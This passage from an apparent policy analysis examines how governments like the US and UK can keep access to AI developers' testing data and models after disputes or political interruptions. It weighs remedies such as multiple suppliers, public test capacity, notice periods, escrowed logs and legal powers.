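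The Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that could control what its software would do. It removed Claude from its systems, which it could do because other companies sell AI models. The rest of the government remained free to use Claude, and CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic. But CAISI can get Anthropic's internal records only from Anthropic. If the dispute makes the company more cautious about sharing them, CAISI's access will suffer because of another department's decision.

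The larger the possible penalty, the more developers will want in return for data. In the earlier invented example, a developer with staff costs of $2 million and a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million needed a benefit of $3 million before it would report. If the possible loss were $2 billion, it would need $22 million. A developer can't remove this risk by behaving well, because under the September ruling its good intentions are no defence.

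### The American request about UK AISI

In September 2026, Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) quotes a senior American official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Politico broke the story and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

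Anthropic, which withheld Mythos 5.1, said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both outcomes are consistent with the request, which set an order for testing but did not forbid sharing.

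Even so, going second can leave a tester with little time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before release. If American testers use 20 of those days, British testers have 10 left. If the Americans use the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, British testing starts only after the model is released.

The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with allies. This is reasonable when a model can find unknown flaws in software. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and they stay exposed for longer if their government learns about the flaws later. The United States also loses early help from a testing body with eight times CAISI's budget.

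UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In terms of the dependence test, he was saying that Astra could partly substitute for Mythos 5.1. Testing Astra can show roughly how well the best models can hack, since leading developers tend to reach similar levels within months of each other, but it can't assess Mythos's own safeguards or reveal faults that only Mythos has.

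In October the British minister announced that the institute would again test leading models before release, so any interruption seems to have been short. But the episode showed that a government can lose its supply even when it has good relations with the holder. The legal powers that Britain has proposed would not fully solve this problem. If the American government imposed export controls, as it did on Anthropic in June, a developer could obey British law only by breaking American law, and would probably leave the British market for a while instead.

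### Fallbacks and their costs

The possible remedies protect against different failures, so a government will need more than one.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | More agreements, and work to make their data comparable | One political decision can stop them all |
| Public test capacity | About $80 million a year at UK AISI's level | Testers still need the model, and cannot see logs |
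| Federally funded research centres as assessors | Extra time and fees for each assessment | They depend on the government departments that sponsor them |
| Notice periods | A payment or other benefit that the holder would lose by leaving early | The holder may supply less useful data once it has decided to leave |
| Copies held by an intermediary | Secure storage, and a risk of theft | Copies go out of date and contain only what the holder deposited |
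| A legal power in reserve | Years of legislation, and expert staff | Weak against a foreign holder |

Adding suppliers protects a government best when they fail independently. If each of five developers independently had a 10 percent chance of ending its cooperation in a given year, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. But if there were also a 5 percent chance that Washington would tell all five to stop sharing with a foreign government, the chance of losing all five would be slightly above 5 percent, about 5,000 times higher. A sixth American developer would therefore add little protection for Britain, and one based elsewhere would add more. Suppliers also cannot replace one another's internal records, because each knows only about its own models.

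A government with its own testing capacity can switch to a substitute faster if the supply stops. Testers who already have working equipment and a library of tasks can start on the day a model goes on sale. Raising CAISI to UK AISI's level would cost about $70 million more a year and would let it check more of what developers tell it.

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors, which would be a cheaper way to add expertise. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are independent organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor. They already have technical staff and secure facilities, and their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

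The centres would add time to each review, although the proposal describes the delay as manageable. A bigger difficulty is that the centres it names already work under Pentagon contracts, so they are independent of Anthropic but not of the department that has blacklisted it. Developers would find it easier to trust a centre sponsored by a department that is not in a dispute with any of them.

A notice period helps only if it is long enough to cover the gap. If ADP had owed the Fed 30 days' notice and given it on the day of Waller's speech, the data would have stopped on 27 September, four days before the shutdown. With 90 days' notice, the Fed would have kept receiving the data until 26 November, after the delayed jobs report came out. Groshen instead proposed that Congress fund BLS for several years at a time, so that it could keep working through a shutdown. This would have protected the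 substitute for ADP's data rather than the ADP supply itself, and it would not have needed ADP's agreement.

Copies held by an intermediary are most useful for investigating the past. If a developer deposited its incident logs every month with a body it trusted, investigators could still read them after the developer had left the agreement. A stored copy of a model would let officials continue tests they had begun. But it would not help them test the next model, just as the Fed could not have used old payroll data to find out how many people lost their jobs in October. Depositing logs is much safer than depositing model weights, which would attract thieves and foreign spies.

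Data collected under a legal power is usually more complete but arrives later. American employers have to report their payrolls to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter, and the census of jobs that ADP uses for its corrections comes from those reports. The census covers nearly every job in the country but appears about five months after the quarter ends. A legal power over AI developers could produce data faster if it required a few short records by fixed dates. Legislators should create this power before officials need it, since they are unlikely to pass a law in the weeks between a developer ceasing to share data and its next release.

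A government should start using its chosen substitute while the original data are still arriving, so that it can compare the two. CAISI could run its own hacking tests on every model for which a developer also shares results, and record the difference between the two scores. If that difference varied between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, CAISI would know the average difference to within about 5 points after four models (10 / √4) and 2.5 points after 16. If the developer then stopped sharing, CAISI could use the average to estimate what the developer's own test would have shown, though the estimate would get less reliable with each new generation of models.

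Officials could also practise for a cutoff once a year by making one real decision twice, first without the developer's data and then with it. If both decisions came out the same, the government would depend on the data less than it thought, but if they differed, officials would know what a substitute had to provide.

Finally, a government can announce in advance how it will act if a developer stops supplying data. For example, officials could say they will assume the developer's next model is at least as good at hacking as the best one they have tested, and will warn power companies and hospitals accordingly. This would cause some false alarms, and if there were too many, the recipients might start to ignore the warnings. But a developer could no longer delay the government's response by withholding data.
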